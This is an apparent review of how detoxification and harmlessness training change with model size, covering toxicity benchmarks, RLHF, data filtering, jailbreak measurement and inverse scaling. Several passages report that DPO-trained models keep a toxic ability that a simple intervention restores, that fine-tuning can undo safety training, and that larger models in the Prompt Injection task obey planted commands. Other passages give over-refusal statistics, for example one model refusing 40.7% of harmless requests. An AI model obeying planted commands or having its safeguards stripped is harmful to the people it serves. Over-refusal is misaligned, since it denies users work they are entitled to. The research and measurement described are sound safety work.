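# How detoxification and harmlessness training change with model size

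## Toxicity, harmlessness training and what "larger" means

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers train it on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and a model that predicts web text well can also produce the abuse that people post there. Researchers use "toxic" to describe rude, hateful or threatening text of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. Detoxification is any method meant to lower the toxicity of a model's output. Harmlessness training, which comes after a model's initial training, has the wider aim of teaching it to refuse or avoid harmful requests and replies, including those without rude words, such as instructions for building a weapon.

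Since 2018, the largest models have grown from about a hundred million parameters (adjustable weights) to hundreds of billions or more. Published results conflict on whether detoxification and harmlessness training work better or worse as models grow, partly because researchers have measured different things and used "larger" to mean different things.

### Where the toxicity comes from

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This objective doesn't distinguish civil continuations from abusive ones, so whichever is more likely in the training text gets the higher probability. Pretraining produces a base model. Fine-tuning is any further training, usually on far less data, and it turns a base model into a chat assistant.

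The toxic share of that text is small. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored two collections of about eight million web documents each with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic on a scale from 0 to 1. In the collection used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, although OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive forums. In an open replica of that collection, the figure was 2.1%. A few percent is evidently enough for models to produce toxic text. For each of the five models tested, the most toxic of 100 texts generated without a prompt scored above 0.5 on average.

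### The methods

Developers can reduce a model's toxicity at nearly every stage. Before pretraining, they can score each document with a word list or a classifier and remove the worst. Once they have a model, they can continue pretraining it on clean text, which shifts its predictions toward that text. They can also change how the model picks tokens during generation, without changing its parameters. The simplest method sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero. A more elaborate one, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. PPLM is slow. On GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation with it and 0.2 seconds without it.

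Prompting works through the input. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of the user's text, and the model carried on in the same manner. A long prompt uses up limited input space, so they also introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. With C for the prompt, X for ordinary text, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model in training, the procedure minimizes

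D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

which measures how far the new model's predictions without the prompt lie from the old model's predictions with it.

In supervised safety tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with the replies the model should give, mostly refusals, and trains the model to reproduce those replies. A small amount of this data often has a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites experiments in which the model replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts after fine-tuning on examples of which about 5% were refusals.

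Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on comparisons between replies instead of example answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful one when their task was to get help, and the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behavior. A second network, the preference model, learned from these choices to score replies, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model toward replies with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs without a separate preference model.

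In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that get past the model's existing training, adds them to the data with the replies the model should have given, trains again, and repeats. In practice, developers combine several methods. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), for example, describes supervised tuning on adversarial prompts, then RLHF with a separate reward model for safety, then context distillation from a safety prompt.

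### Suppressing an ability and never learning it

Nearly all of these methods act on a model that can already write toxic text. They make such text less likely but may leave the ability in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how a version of GPT-2 represents toxicity internally before and after training it with DPO. The model kept the toxic capability and had only learned to bypass it, and a simple intervention brought the toxic behavior back.

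Filtering aims to keep the model from learning the material at all. For dangerous knowledge this can work well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines the two approaches. It filters out medical text, used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then every fifty steps of pretraining it takes one step that raises the model's error on part of the removed text.

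Toxicity seems to be a different problem from dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues judge filtering insufficient against toxicity, and they suspect this is because hazardous facts are exact and appear in few documents, while a model needs no exact knowledge to be rude. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding toxic data to the pretraining of 1B models made the base model more toxic but its toxicity easier to remove afterwards. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate targets. Some of the cleanest comparisons across model sizes concern knowledge, so their results may not carry over to toxicity.

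### How researchers measure the results

Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts test from 100,000 sentences of web text, taking a quarter from each of four bands of toxicity and cutting each sentence in half. The model continues each first half 25 times, and Perspective API scores every continuation for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

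Suppose a model continues each of two prompts four times. The first prompt's continuations have toxicity scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.15, and the second's have scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The maxima are 0.70 and 0.30, so expected maximum toxicity is 0.50. One of the two prompts has a continuation above the threshold, so toxicity probability is also 0.50, although only one continuation in eight is toxic. If detoxification lowers the 0.70 to 0.48, expected maximum toxicity falls to 0.39 and toxicity probability falls to zero.

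GPT-2 scored 0.75 and 0.88 on the two measures when the prompts were toxic, and 0.51 and 0.48 when they were not. Both measures describe a worst case, so they depend on how many continuations the tester draws. A model that writes something toxic 3% of the time has a 0.53 probability of doing so at least once in 25 tries, but only 0.14 in 5 tries. A Stanford page on the test, AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, warns for this reason that the five-sample scores on one widely used leaderboard are not comparable with the original ones. The classifier also makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues agreed with its labels on 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts, and such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority group.

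The usual measure of harmlessness training is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its harmlessness training should prevent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) submits each request with and without the attack, which shows how many unsafe replies the model gives when it is not attacked. The number of tries matters a great deal here too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent try has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 400. Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as successes, 90 tries against a model that never replies unsafely will still produce at least one recorded success 60% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement*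 (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gap between two rates is evidence of relative safety when both rates estimate comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities validly. Many published comparisons do not meet both conditions.

A model could drive its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so testers also need the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it for 21 open models alongside harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that draw an unsafe reply. Across models the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Four of their models show the spread:

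| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refuses far more often than the other three models but is still unsafe in more than a tenth of cases. An overall refusal rate, which counts refusals of harmless and harmful requests together, would make it look like the most careful of the four. *RefusalBench* (2026) found the same problem in frontier models given biology questions. The model that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones ranked only seventh by overall refusals.

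### Effectiveness, robustness and cost

Effectiveness, robustness and overhead are separate measures. Effectiveness is how far a method lowers unwanted output in ordinary use. Robustness is how much of that reduction survives jailbreaks or harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that weakens harmlessness training, whether deliberately or accidentally. Relearning is the return of a suppressed behavior after further training. Overhead includes the data and computing a method needs, any over-refusal or slower generation it causes, and the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses through harmlessness training. Researchers can relate overhead to model size with an effort exponent, where the necessary training grows in proportion to model size raised to that exponent.

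Testing models only before a fine-tuning attack can misrank them for robustness. Glarou and Jaggi compared their interleaved suppression, which is applied during pretraining, with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's handling of the unwanted topic. At 521 million parameters, RMU was slightly more effective before the attack. It raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on correct answers to medical questions by 5.10, against 4.79 for interleaved suppression. But fine-tuning on 0.16 million tokens of medical papers was enough to bring the RMU model's loss on such papers back to that of an unfiltered model, while the other model needed 1.58 million.

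Larger models can likewise be easier to train for safety but do worse on a particular safety test. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data and that it was harder to balance harmful replies against false refusals in them. But when prompts tried to get the models to execute malicious code, the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B model 3.8%. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for results that get worse as models get larger.

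### What counts as a larger model

Model size usually means the number of parameters, written N, so a 7B model has seven billion. But developers usually also train bigger models on more text and with more compute, and the resulting models are more capable. Any of these differences might explain a change in toxicity. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore calls parameter count alone an ambiguous measure and recommends also plotting results against training compute and a capability score.

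A "larger" model can have more parameters but the same amount of training text, or more of both. Askell and colleagues trained models from 13M to 52B parameters on the same 400 billion tokens, or about 31,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 8 for the largest. Glarou and Jaggi gave every model about 20 tokens per parameter, so their 1,030M model processed nine times as much text as their 113M model. Because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, this ninefold increase in parameters took about eighty times the compute, whereas it would have taken nine times with Askell and colleagues' fixed token count. If toxicity rises with parameter count when the text is fixed, the larger models have learned more from the same toxic passages. If the amount of text grows too, they have also been trained on more such passages, and the trend alone cannot separate the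 two effects.

Differences in capability especially distort toxicity comparisons for small models, which may appear less toxic because they write badly. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested models in 17 languages for *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, and the least toxic of their multilingual models had 560 million parameters. Its continuations averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they suspect that its low score reflects short, poor completions.

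Models from different developers differ in data, filtering and fine-tuning recipe as well as size. Among base models from many developers, Jain and colleagues found almost no correlation between parameter count and toxicity (r = 0.015). Within Pythia, a family whose sizes share the same pretraining data, toxicity rose with size and leveled off near 2.8B parameters. Differences between developers had evidently obscured this trend. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that refusal and compliance varied less within families than between them, which suggests that the developer's recipe has more influence than size.

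Comparing models within a family, where one developer trains several sizes in much the same way, removes much of this noise, but researchers need to check how similar the training was each time. Canale asks for at least five sizes over a hundredfold range, with identical data and recipe, and with base models available so that a researcher can apply one safety procedure to all of them. Pythia meets these criteria, with 16 models from 70M to 12B parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 covers 0.5B to 72B, but its sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings. For Llama 3, Meta tailored the mix of safety data to each model size, so a difference in safety between the 8B and 405B chat models may come from the mix as much as from the number of parameters.

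## Toxicity and inverse scaling in released models

The cheapest way to study the effect of size is to give the same test to existing models that come in several sizes. Researchers don't have to train anything, so they can study models of sizes that few laboratories could afford to train for an experiment. But they have to accept the models as the developer made them. This is a serious drawback for chat models, but a minor one for base models from the same family, because those differ in little besides size.

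### Toxicity in base models

DeepMind's Gopher family covers the widest range of sizes, with six base models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) first measured the toxicity of text the models generated without a prompt. Perspective API gave this text low toxicity scores, slightly below those of the training data, and the scores did not rise with model size.

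The result was different when the models were given prompts. Rae and colleagues took a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences, sampled 25 continuations for each, and grouped the results by how toxic the prompt was. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and this effect grew with model size until it leveled off near 7.1B parameters. The plateau is based on similar results from only two models, 7.1B and 280B. The family has no model between them, so a rise or dip in that range would have gone unnoticed.

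The most likely explanation is that larger models are better at their training task, which is predicting text. Abusive text on the web tends to appear with more abusive text, and a good predictor learns that pattern. Another result in the same paper fits this explanation. Rae and colleagues gave the models 20 labeled comments and asked them to classify others as toxic or not. The 280B model reached an AUC of about 0.76, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The smaller models did much worse, and some did no better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

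If larger models produce toxic text because they follow the context more closely, a civil context should also affect them more. Rae and colleagues began the conversation with a prompt describing Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive. With this prompt, toxicity no longer rose with size, and from 117M parameters upward it fell slightly, except on the most toxic inputs. Askell and colleagues found the same flattening in their own models. The comparison with the unprompted models is not exact, because Rae and colleagues had to turn the sentence fragments given to those models into questions to fit a dialogue.

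Meta's first LLaMA models are a less clear case. For *LLaMA* (2023), Meta ran all 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts through four model sizes, took the most probable continuation for each, and averaged the toxicity scores. It then repeated the test with an opening line that asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion.

| LLaMA size | Average toxicity, plain prompt | Average toxicity, polite completion requested |
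|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13B | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 33B | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 65B | 0.128 | 0.141 |

Meta concluded that toxicity increases with size. With the plain prompt, though, the three smallest models score about the same, so the conclusion depends on the 65B model alone. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the jump, given the number of prompts, but with only one model per size, we can't tell whether it was caused by size or by something particular to that training run. The effect of the polite request is even more surprising. It lowered the score at 7B and raised it at 65B, the opposite of what the Gopher result would suggest. This may be partly because a one-line instruction is a much weaker cue than a prompt that sets up a whole conversation, and a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

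Meta also noted that earlier work had found no difference in toxicity between Gopher and Chinchilla, a 70B-parameter DeepMind model that is smaller than Gopher but performs better. Meta suggested that toxicity may be related to size only within a model family.

The Pythia models are useful for checking this because they share their pretraining data. Jain and colleagues gave each model 5,000 English prompts, much longer than the older test's half sentences, and drew ten continuations per prompt. Toxicity rose modestly with size and leveled off near 2.8B. Models of 1B and above exceeded the 70M model by at least 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while 2.8B and 12B differed by at most 0.1. Jain and colleagues think that toxic language is part of the rare material in the training text, which only models above roughly a billion parameters are large enough to capture. They compare this with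 the finding that larger models memorize more.

In both Gopher and Pythia, toxicity rises with size among small models and then changes little, although the rise stops at different sizes. The LLaMA figures fit this pattern up to 33B but not beyond. None of the three shows a steady increase in toxicity up to the largest models.

### Toxicity in chat models

Once developers have trained models to behave well, it is hard to find a trend in toxicity with size. Jain and colleagues tested two tuned families at 7B, 13B and 70B in ten languages. Average toxicity first fell and then rose with size in Llama 2-Chat, while the reverse happened in Tulu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI trained with DPO. Both families start from the same Llama 2 base models, so the opposite trends must come from the developers' later training or from noise. Noise is a serious possibility because the differences in every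 comparison with a 70B model were below 0.15 standard deviations.

Tuning had a larger effect. Across the 62 models in the study, base models were 0.40 standard deviations more toxic than instruction-tuned models and 0.43 more toxic than preference-tuned ones. Tuning also weakened the models' tendency to match the toxicity of the prompt. The correlation between the toxicity of prompt and continuation was 0.65 in base models and 0.49 in preference-tuned ones. For highly toxic prompts alone, the correlation in preference-tuned models was 0.16.

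Jain and colleagues speculate about why small tuned models might behave irregularly, but they did not test their explanations. Developers may not adjust the training settings for small models, or may train them with reward models built around the output of larger models. Harmful behavior may also be harder to train out of small models.

Toxicity is even lower in more recent chat models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the models it tested, with no substantial difference between open-weight and proprietary ones. When nearly all scores are near the minimum, a test with ordinary prompts cannot show much of a size effect even if there is one.

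### TruthfulQA

Toxicity and false beliefs can both get worse because a model gets better at predicting text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and superstition, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions are meant to elicit what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability in the training text. A model may repeat a popular myth because it has learned its data too well, whereas it gets a long multiplication wrong because it has learned too little from its data.

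The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model, the 175B version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350M version of GPT-3 repeated that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, whereas the 175B version predicted seven years of bad luck.

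This example also shows a weakness in the measure. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" scored as well as a correct explanation, and small models earned credit for saying little. Meta's LLaMA paper reports the share of GPT-3's answers that are both true and informative as 19% for 1.3B, 19% for 6B and 25% for 175B, which shows no inverse trend. Lin and colleagues had also tried out 437 of the questions on the 175B version of GPT-3 and dropped those it reliably got right, which biases the test against the largest model in that family.

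Two results are good answers to such objections. Larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models gain nothing by being vague, and the 6B GPT-Neo/J model trailed the 125M one by 12%. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording but no misconception behind them, so the form of the questions did not cause their worse results.

The trend did not last. Gopher's truthfulness improved between 1.4B and 280B, and Rae and colleagues report that the 280B model was the first to do significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. In the LLaMA family, the share of truthful answers rose with each increase in size, from 33% at 7B to 47%, 52% and then 57% at 65B, while toxicity in the same four models stayed flat or rose. Researchers often explain both problems by imitation of the training text, but a base model that avoids more popular falsehoods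 evidently does not become less toxic as a result.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) cites a finding by Amin that would explain the reversal. In base models, reasoning and truthfulness moved in opposite directions below a critical scale and improved together above it. The paper places all early 2026 frontier models above that scale. If this is right, the 2021 result described a stage that larger models have since passed.

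### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, held after TruthfulQA, that offered prize money for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers wanted to learn how common such tasks were. Each entrant submitted at least 300 examples and results on GPT-3. The organizers then ran the tasks on other model families, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not have tuned their examples to. They plotted results against training compute rather than parameters, over about five orders of magnitude.

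Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize of $5,000. No one won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, because no task met the criteria for them. In particular, many submissions did not show convincingly enough that failure on the task would matter in the real world.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by suspected cause. In some tasks, a strong prior from pretraining overrides the instruction in the prompt. In one, the model imitates a common human mistake. Others contain an easier "distractor" task that a model can perform instead of the intended one. In the remaining two, the worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. The table's last column gives results from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models.

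| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM, 1B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Strong prior | Falls, then rises |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase an unusual ending | Strong prior | Falls, then rises |
| Redefine | Use a familiar symbol in a new meaning | Strong prior | Falls |
| Prompt Injection | Copy text without obeying a command in it | Strong prior | Falls |
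| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid inference that people often reject | Unwanted imitation | Falls, then rises |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Distractor task | Falls |
| NeQA | Answer questions with "not" inserted | Distractor task | Falls, then rises |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | Falls, then rises |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Distractor task | Falls |
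| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | Falls, then rises |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that repeat one answer | Misleading examples | Rises |

Hindsight Neglect shows how a larger model can do worse without having less knowledge. The prompt describes ten bets and labels each decision to take one as right or wrong. One man has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, so the bet's expected value is 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5, or about −$819. He loses, and the label is "wrong". Another has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250, an expected value of $173.50. He wins, and the label is "right". In all ten examples, people win if the bet's expected value is positive and lose if it is negative.

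In the test question, the man has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, so the expected value is −$46.70, but he gets lucky and wins. The correct label is "wrong". Two rules fit the ten examples equally well. One is to work out the expected value, and the other is to check whether the person won. Small models learn neither rule and score about 50%. Somewhat larger models consistently apply the easier rule, checking whether the person won, and score well below 50%. Accuracy dropped across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every question right.

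### Trends that turn around

Wei and colleagues saw such recoveries in six of the eleven tasks when they included their largest PaLM model, which had 540B parameters and had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Performance on these six tasks was U-shaped, meaning that it fell up to some model size and then rose again. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and performance on the remaining task, Repetitive Algebra, improved throughout.

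Their explanation generalizes the one for Hindsight Neglect. A small model can do neither the true task nor the distractor, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor, so its answers are systematically wrong. A large model can recognize the true task and do it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits the tasks with distractors or misleading examples fairly well, but it is less clear why it should apply where the cause is a strong prior or imitation. McKenzie and colleagues considered those trends harder to predict, since further training strengthens the patterns that cause the errors.

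A U-shaped curve also doesn't always mean that performance fully recovers. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues had only four model sizes, so whether a curve counts as U-shaped often depends on a single model.

Changes to the prompt helped about as much as scale. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, all four remaining inverse trends became flat or U-shaped. When the example also included the reasoning, performance on several tasks improved steadily with model size, and on Modus Tollens every size came close to 100%. This matters for judging today's models, many of which write out their reasoning without being shown how. GPT-4, the newest model in either paper, did well on Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below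 every GPT-3 model.

Inverse scaling still appears in newer model families, but recent examples mostly concern ability. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models did worse, in Llama models from 1B to 405B as well as in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. The paper reports a very large effect on them, 1.34 standard deviations, but part of this is due to selecting problems that showed the effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies the amount of computing a model does while answering, rather than its number of parameters, using tasks designed so that more computing lowers accuracy.

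### Which of these tests concern suppressed output

Most of the prize tasks do not directly concern detoxification. Rounding numbers and judging bets test whether a model interprets the prompt correctly. Performance on these tasks recovers at larger sizes, but this is not evidence about whether larger models are easier to keep from insulting people.

The connection between toxicity and inverse scaling is closest when the likely continuation is itself harmful. McKenzie and colleagues class toxicity, social bias and the TruthfulQA falsehoods together as unwanted imitation, and they cite results in which the largest GPT-3 models produced the most toxic text. But Wei and colleagues' account of recovery doesn't apply to toxicity in base models, because it requires a true task that the larger model eventually recognizes. A base model that continues an abusive sentence with more abuse is already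 doing the task it was pretrained to do. Greater size alone shouldn't make it stop unless the context or later training gives it a different task, as Rae and colleagues' dialogue prompt did.

Memo Trap resembles suppression in another way, because the model must hold back the usual ending of a memorized phrase when the prompt asks for a different one. In one part of the task, which uses offensive material, models that should have written a positive statement reproduced racist segregation-era laws from the United States. GPT-4's poor score here is therefore more relevant to this subject than its perfect score on Hindsight Neglect. It is still only a hint, because a single line in the prompt is a far weaker restraint than harmlessness training. The scoring is also imperfect because it compares the probabilities of two next words, and a model might pick the usual word as the start of a longer,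 unusual ending.

The Prompt Injection task concerns robustness. The model has to copy or capitalize sentences, and the prompt tells it to ignore any commands they contain. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training and then got worse. Small models could not copy the sentences, medium-sized models could, and larger models had become good enough at following instructions that they also obeyed the planted command. McKenzie and colleagues thought this trend was the most likely of all the trends to continue, because models at the time could not distinguish a developer's instructions from other text. They added that developers could mark the parts of the input separately. The jailbreak tests in a later section involve the same tension between following instructions and resisting them.

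These tests measure how strong an unwanted tendency is before training to suppress it, or how well a prompt can restrain it. None of them compares how well such training works at different model sizes.

### Harmful requests to released chat models

Tests of finished chat models are more relevant here, because their developers have already worked to suppress harmful output. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) built M-ALERT, a test with about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages, sorted into 32 categories from hate speech to tax fraud. They ran it on about 40 models and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier to judge whether each reply was safe.

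Friedrich and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the chat models. A 3B Llama model beat several models of 22B to 32B, and Google's 9B Gemma 2 did best overall. Larger models still tended to be somewhat safer, and the 3B Llama did worse than its 8B predecessor. But models of the same size could differ widely. In English, 97.8% of the replies from the 8B Llama 3 were safe, against 68.8% for Cohere's 8B Aya 23. Most of the models they examined closely scored above 93%, which leaves little room for size to make a difference.

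The trend was clearer among the study's base models, where larger models tended to be safer. This seems to contradict the Pythia result, where larger base models were more toxic. The different judges are probably not the main reason, since Jain and colleagues found that scores from Perspective API and an earlier version of Llama Guard agreed well (r = 0.78). The prompts differ more. M-ALERT consists largely of requests and questions, whereas Jain and colleagues used the first halves of web documents. Many of these were abusive, and a model that follows context closely will continue them with more abuse. The base models in M-ALERT also differed by up to 10 percentage points at similar sizes, so their training text may have affected the trend too.

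In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to harmful programming requests, such as requests for malware or ways around copy protection. They gave 509 prompts to 70 models; those with disclosed sizes ranged from 3B to 504B parameters. They trained a classifier on a thousand hand-labeled replies and used it to sort the output into refusals, harmless help, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one.

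Larger models did better, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between size and harmful answers without a warning was −0.27, and between size and refusals it was +0.21. For harmless help it was close to zero (−0.01), so larger models mostly moved from complying to refusing and did not become more inclined to offer a safe alternative. A linear relation with size accounts for about 7% of the variation among models in harmful answers (the square of −0.27). Many of the most capable models of the time are missing from this analysis, either because Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out models above a price limit or because the models had no published size.

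### Safety effort as a confound

Such a correlation is hard to interpret because the developers of large models are not a random sample. A company that can pay for a 400B model can usually also pay for more annotators, more red-teaming (organized attempts to make the model misbehave) and more rounds of tuning, and it has more to lose from a scandal. Small models come from such companies too, but also from university groups and hobbyists. If safety effort lowers the rate of harmful answers and tends to grow with model size, larger models will look safer even if size itself has no effect.

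In terms of a tenfold increase in size, the observed change in the harmful-answer rate is roughly

(change due to size, at equal safety effort) + (change due to the extra safety effort).

Suppose that a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the toxicity rate by 2 percentage points at equal safety effort, but that developers of larger models do enough extra safety work to lower it by 5. A survey of released models would then show a fall of 3 points, so size would appear to reduce toxicity when it actually increases it. The survey measures only the combined effect, and researchers cannot easily correct for the extra work because developers rarely publish what they spend on each model's safety.

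There is good indirect evidence that the second term is large. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested several fine-tuned versions of open models, including the Hermes and Dolphin series, whose makers deliberately avoided refusals or removed them from the training data. Most were more harmful than the same-sized models they came from, and at least one of the worst had only 7B parameters. If models of this kind are mostly small, they would produce some of the negative correlation by themselves. The gap of 29 percentage points between two 8B models in M-ALERT also suggests that the second term is large, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the quality of safety tuning explains the differences they saw.

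The bias need not always favor large models. Meta gave its smaller Llama 3 models a larger proportion of safety data, which would make them look better relative to the 405B model than if all the models had received the same proportion. A developer might also give a small model more safety tuning because it expects people to run it without an outside filter. Al-Kaswan and colleagues noticed that some Google and OpenAI services cut off or blocked harmful output with what seemed to be a separate filter, and they counted the result as harmless. That is the right way to count for a user, but it means the score reflects both the filter and the model's own training.

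## Detoxifying trained models of different sizes

Surveys of released models mix the effect of size with the effect of each developer's safety work. Experimenters can avoid this by applying one detoxification method to trained models of several sizes and measuring toxicity before and after. Researchers at NVIDIA and at Anthropic have each done this, and in both cases the largest model was about four thousand times the size of the smallest. NVIDIA's largest model was the hardest to detoxify, but Anthropic's largest models improved the most.

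### Fine-tuning on clean text

In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) studied five base models with 126M, 357M, 1.3B, 8.3B and 530B parameters, all trained on the same English corpus. They used each model to generate 25 continuations for every one of the about 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts.

Before detoxification, the models were almost equally toxic. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.57 for the other four, and toxicity probability ranged from 57% to 59%. Wang and colleagues concluded that toxicity comes from the training data rather than model size.

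They then fine-tuned every model on clean text from two different sources. The established method, DAPT, takes the text from the web. Perspective API scores several million documents for toxicity, and every model trains on the same least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents.

In the new method, SGEAT, each model generates its own training text. In the best version, the model first generates 100,000 documents without a prompt. The researchers score them for toxicity with Perspective API, keep the 25,000 least toxic, and use the first half of each as a prompt, since it has already led to clean text once. The model continues each prompt four times, and the researchers keep the least toxic 50,000 of the resulting 100,000 texts. The model then trains on these for three epochs (passes through the data), with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token.

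Wang and colleagues think self-written text is efficient because the model was already likely to produce it, so training on it directly affects what the model tends to write. A small test supports this. Training the 126M model on text written by the 1.3B model lowered its expected maximum toxicity to 0.41, compared with 0.39 for its own text. More varied text also lowered toxicity further. Text generated from only the single cleanest prompt had almost no toxicity, but training on it lowered the 1.3B model's score only to 0.53, while text from all 25,000 prompts lowered it to 0.43.

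The table gives toxicity probability before and after each treatment. It also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. A perplexity of 10 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

| Model | Untreated | After web text (DAPT) | After self-written text (SGEAT) | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity after SGEAT |
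|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 19.55 |
| 357M | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 14.39 |
| 1.3B | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 11.19 |
| 8.3B | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| 530B | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.86 |

SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and by 16 in the largest. With web text, the reductions were 20 and 10 points. Perplexity also rose the most in the largest model, by 25%, compared with 10% in the smallest.

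Human ratings followed the same pattern. For 300 of the prompts, crowdworkers rated each model's most toxic continuation. SGEAT lowered the average human toxicity score from 0.42 to 0.32 at 126M, but only from 0.42 to 0.38 at 530B.

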